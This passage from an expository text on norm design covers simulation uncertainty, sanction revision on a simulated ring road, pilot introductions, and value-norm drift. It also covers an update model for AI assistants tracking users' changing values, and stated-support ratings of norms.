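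Even these wide distributions did not capture the UK's actual deaths well. The stricter scenario predicted too few deaths, and in both scenarios the epidemic began too slowly. The distributions allowed for uncertain inputs but not for processes missing from the program or for a poor choice of scenario. The original team had not claimed it could forecast the death count. Its main message was that the country would need several measures at once and that doing nothing would be disastrous, and neither conclusion depends on an exact number.

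Calibration can narrow a range by discarding inputs that don't reproduce past data. But in the carbon tax model, calibrating against fifty years of history still left a tenfold range of future emissions. A designer should calibrate anyway to remove inputs that are clearly wrong, but data collected under the old norm may not narrow the inputs that determine how people respond to a new one.

### Revising norms in use

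An authority can learn about those inputs by putting a norm in force and revising it based on the results. In *Data-Driven Revision of Conditional Norms in Multi-Agent Systems*, Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues use records of how agents behave to write and revise prohibitions with deadlines. They point out that designers find it hard to write norms that achieve their objectives in every situation, and that the objectives may change.

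A simpler method revises only the sanctions and keeps the content of the norms fixed. Its test case is a simulated two-lane ring road, where the city's goals are short trips and few halted cars. One norm sets a speed limit and the other sets a minimum distance between cars. Each driver has a maximum amount it is willing to pay for breaking each norm.

A supervising program records whether drivers obey each norm and whether the city meets its goals. It keeps separate records for light and heavy traffic and for roads with and without an obstacle. From these records it estimates two probabilities for each norm:

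P(goals met | norm obeyed) and P(goals met | norm violated)

If the city misses its goals too often, the simplest strategy raises the sanction when the first probability is higher and lowers it when the second is higher. Lowering a sanction can be right, because some norms do harm when everyone obeys them. A more precise strategy calculates how much violations of both norms must change together for the city to reach its target.

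The twelve experiments used different mixes of drivers and different limits on speed and distance. Each had 256 possible settings of the sanctions, of which between 3 and 96 were good enough. The precise strategy needed between 2 and 12 revisions on average. In the hardest experiment, with only three good settings, it needed about 12, while five other strategies needed between 20 and 52. Trying the settings in random order would take about 63 revisions, so the precise strategy was about five times as fast as chance, while the slowest strategy was only slightly faster than chance. In the easiest experiment, random trials would find a good setting in fewer than two revisions, so no strategy could save much time.

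The supervising program starts without information about how well the norms work, so it can correct a designer's mistakes about that. But the experiments assumed accurate estimates of what drivers prefer and how much they would pay, and these preferences never changed. The experiments therefore didn't test the method against the mistake designers are most likely to make, misjudging the people.

The drivers were also simulated, whereas a real population would have to live through every revision. An authority that changes its tax code once a year would need twelve years for twelve revisions, and taxpayers might change their behaviour in anticipation of the next one. The search also assumes that each setting produces the same behaviour whatever came before it. The Haifa day-care centres are a counterexample, since parents kept coming late after the fine ended.

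### Pilots and staged introduction

A pilot limits the damage from a bad norm by applying it to part of the population first. Its value depends on whether the harm ends when the norm does. Suppose a new norm will either raise or lower a society's score by 0.4, and the authority will know which after one year. Introducing the norm everywhere risks a loss of 0.4 in that year, while a pilot in a tenth of the districts risks only 0.04.

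If the authority can repeal a bad norm without lasting effects, the pilot reduces the possible gain and the possible loss in the first year by the same amount, so it is worthwhile only if the norm is more likely to be bad than good. But if the harm continues for four years after repeal, the total harm from a bad norm is 2.0 if it is introduced everywhere and 0.2 if it is piloted. The pilot is then the better choice if the chance of a bad norm exceeds one in six.

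This calculation assumes that the authority learns as much from a nationwide introduction as from a pilot, which understates the value of pilots. In a pilot, the districts without the norm provide a comparison, especially if the authority chose them at random. After a nationwide introduction, the authority may be unable to tell whether the norm or something else changed the outcome.

Pilots can also be misleading. In the Colombian firewood experiment, a three-round pilot would have favoured the quota, which later failed. People may also behave differently under a rule they know is temporary, as Lucas argued about tax surcharges.

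When an authority cautiously starts with a small fine and raises it in stages, crowding out can make the first stage misleading. The large bonus increased the German students' contributions, but Bowles and Polanía-Reyes estimate that a small one would have reduced them. An authority that started small might therefore abandon an incentive that works at full size.

Some norms can do serious harm before any results arrive. If a fishing quota is twice what the stock can bear, the fleet may have destroyed the fishery by the time anyone notices. Starting with a low quota and raising it as the fish counts come in is safer, although fishermen lose income in the years when they could have caught more. Other norms have no cautious starting point. An authority that evicts bankrupt tenants for a trial period can't undo the consequences for those who lose their homes. Simulation is particularly useful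 for such norms because it can identify possible harms that would rule out a trial.

### When values and norms drift

A norm that suits a society when it takes effect may not suit it later. In *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium*, Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues (2026) describe a system of people and software as in equilibrium when its norms agree with its members' values. They argue that this equilibrium is temporary, because members come and go, their values change, and new technology and regulations change the norms. A vaccination requirement, for example, becomes outdated when the pandemic ends.

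A small shift in values can reverse a ranking even if behaviour stays the same. Montes and Sierra's equality system scores 0.95 for equality and −0.28 for fairness, while their fairness system scores 0.60 for equality and 0.93 for fairness. If a designer combines the two values in a weighted average, the fairness system ranks higher when equality has a weight of 0.75, and the equality system ranks higher when that weight rises to 0.80.

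| Weight on equality | Equality system | Fairness system |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| 75% | 0.64 | 0.68 |

The ranking reverses when the weight on equality falls below about 78%. The designer could not foresee this by improving the model's behavioural rule, because the weight depends on what people want from the norms.

Ajmeri and colleagues note that existing methods for revising norms often respond only to whether people comply or whether the system meets its objectives. The supervising program on the ring road works this way, so it would keep raising or lowering sanctions to keep trips short even if the drivers had come to care more about safety. High compliance doesn't guarantee that people agree with a norm either, since they may obey only because they fear the sanction. Ajmeri and colleagues therefore propose measuring the mismatch between norms and values directly, using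 evidence such as repeated violations, open objections and whether people see enforcement as fair.

They also warn against revising norms too fast. People stop trusting norms that lag behind events, but they can't coordinate if norms change too often. Their paper is a research agenda, so it has no experiments showing what pace of revision is too fast or how well the proposed measures would work.

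Simple mathematics can help with the question of speed. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model people whose values change through social influence, experience and the use of personal AI assistants. The conditions to which those values have to adapt drift slowly and sometimes shift abruptly. Each assistant keeps a model M of its user's values V and updates it at every step:

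M(t + 1) = (1 − λ) × M(t) + λ × V(t)

The number λ is the speed of updating. If V moves steadily by v at each step, the gap between the two settles at v/λ. The same formula applies to an authority that moves its norms a fraction λ of the way towards people's values each year. If values move by 0.02 a year and λ is 0.1, the norms end up 0.2 behind, and doubling λ halves that gap to 0.1.

In simulations by Tomašev and colleagues, assistants that strongly reinforce an old picture of a user's values can hold people back when conditions change. The researchers suggest using such simple models to test hypotheses quickly and narrow down the questions for more expensive simulations with many agents. This is a sensible way to save money. For example, the hand calculations for the tax model cost almost nothing, and after doing them a designer would know to spend the budget for detailed simulation on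 incomes and evasion.

The simple model may reject a good norm because it lacks the process that makes the norm work. For instance, a model of the Clean Up game without reputations would show no benefit from letting players recognise one another. The more compute-intensive simulation also can't replace a test with people, since both stages may contain the same mistake about behaviour.

### Relying on stated support

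A designer who distrusts all these models can go back to Serramia and colleagues' approach, in which someone states how much each norm supports each value. This approach doesn't simulate a society, so it avoids model error.

A newer form of the approach derives a norm's support for a value from judgements about actions. For each value, somebody rates how praiseworthy it is to perform an action and how praiseworthy it is to skip it, on a scale from −1 to +1. The two ratings can't both be positive or both be negative. An obligation supports a value if the action is good to perform and bad to skip. In a small example, people walking between two places find rubbish in their way.

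| Action | Civility: perform | Civility: skip | Saving time: perform | Saving time: skip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean up the rubbish | 0.8 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Kick it aside | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

These ratings are easier to read and dispute than a score from a complicated simulation, and they don't change when a programmer rewrites a behavioural rule.

But the ratings still depend partly on predictions. Kicking the rubbish aside gets −1 for civility because it could spread the rubbish, block other people or hurt them. Whoever supplies the rating is predicting these consequences from a model of the world that they haven't written down. The ratings also don't account for whether people will obey, so a duty to clean up has the same rating whether everyone complies or nobody does.

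The Haifa fine shows how this can go wrong. Because it penalises lateness, it would get a positive rating for punctuality, and it would also score well in a model with calculating parents. But late arrivals doubled after the fine was introduced.

Stated support works better for setting limits. People may reject a norm that lets officials open private letters, regardless of its effects on crime. A designer can remove such norms before simulating or trying out the rest.
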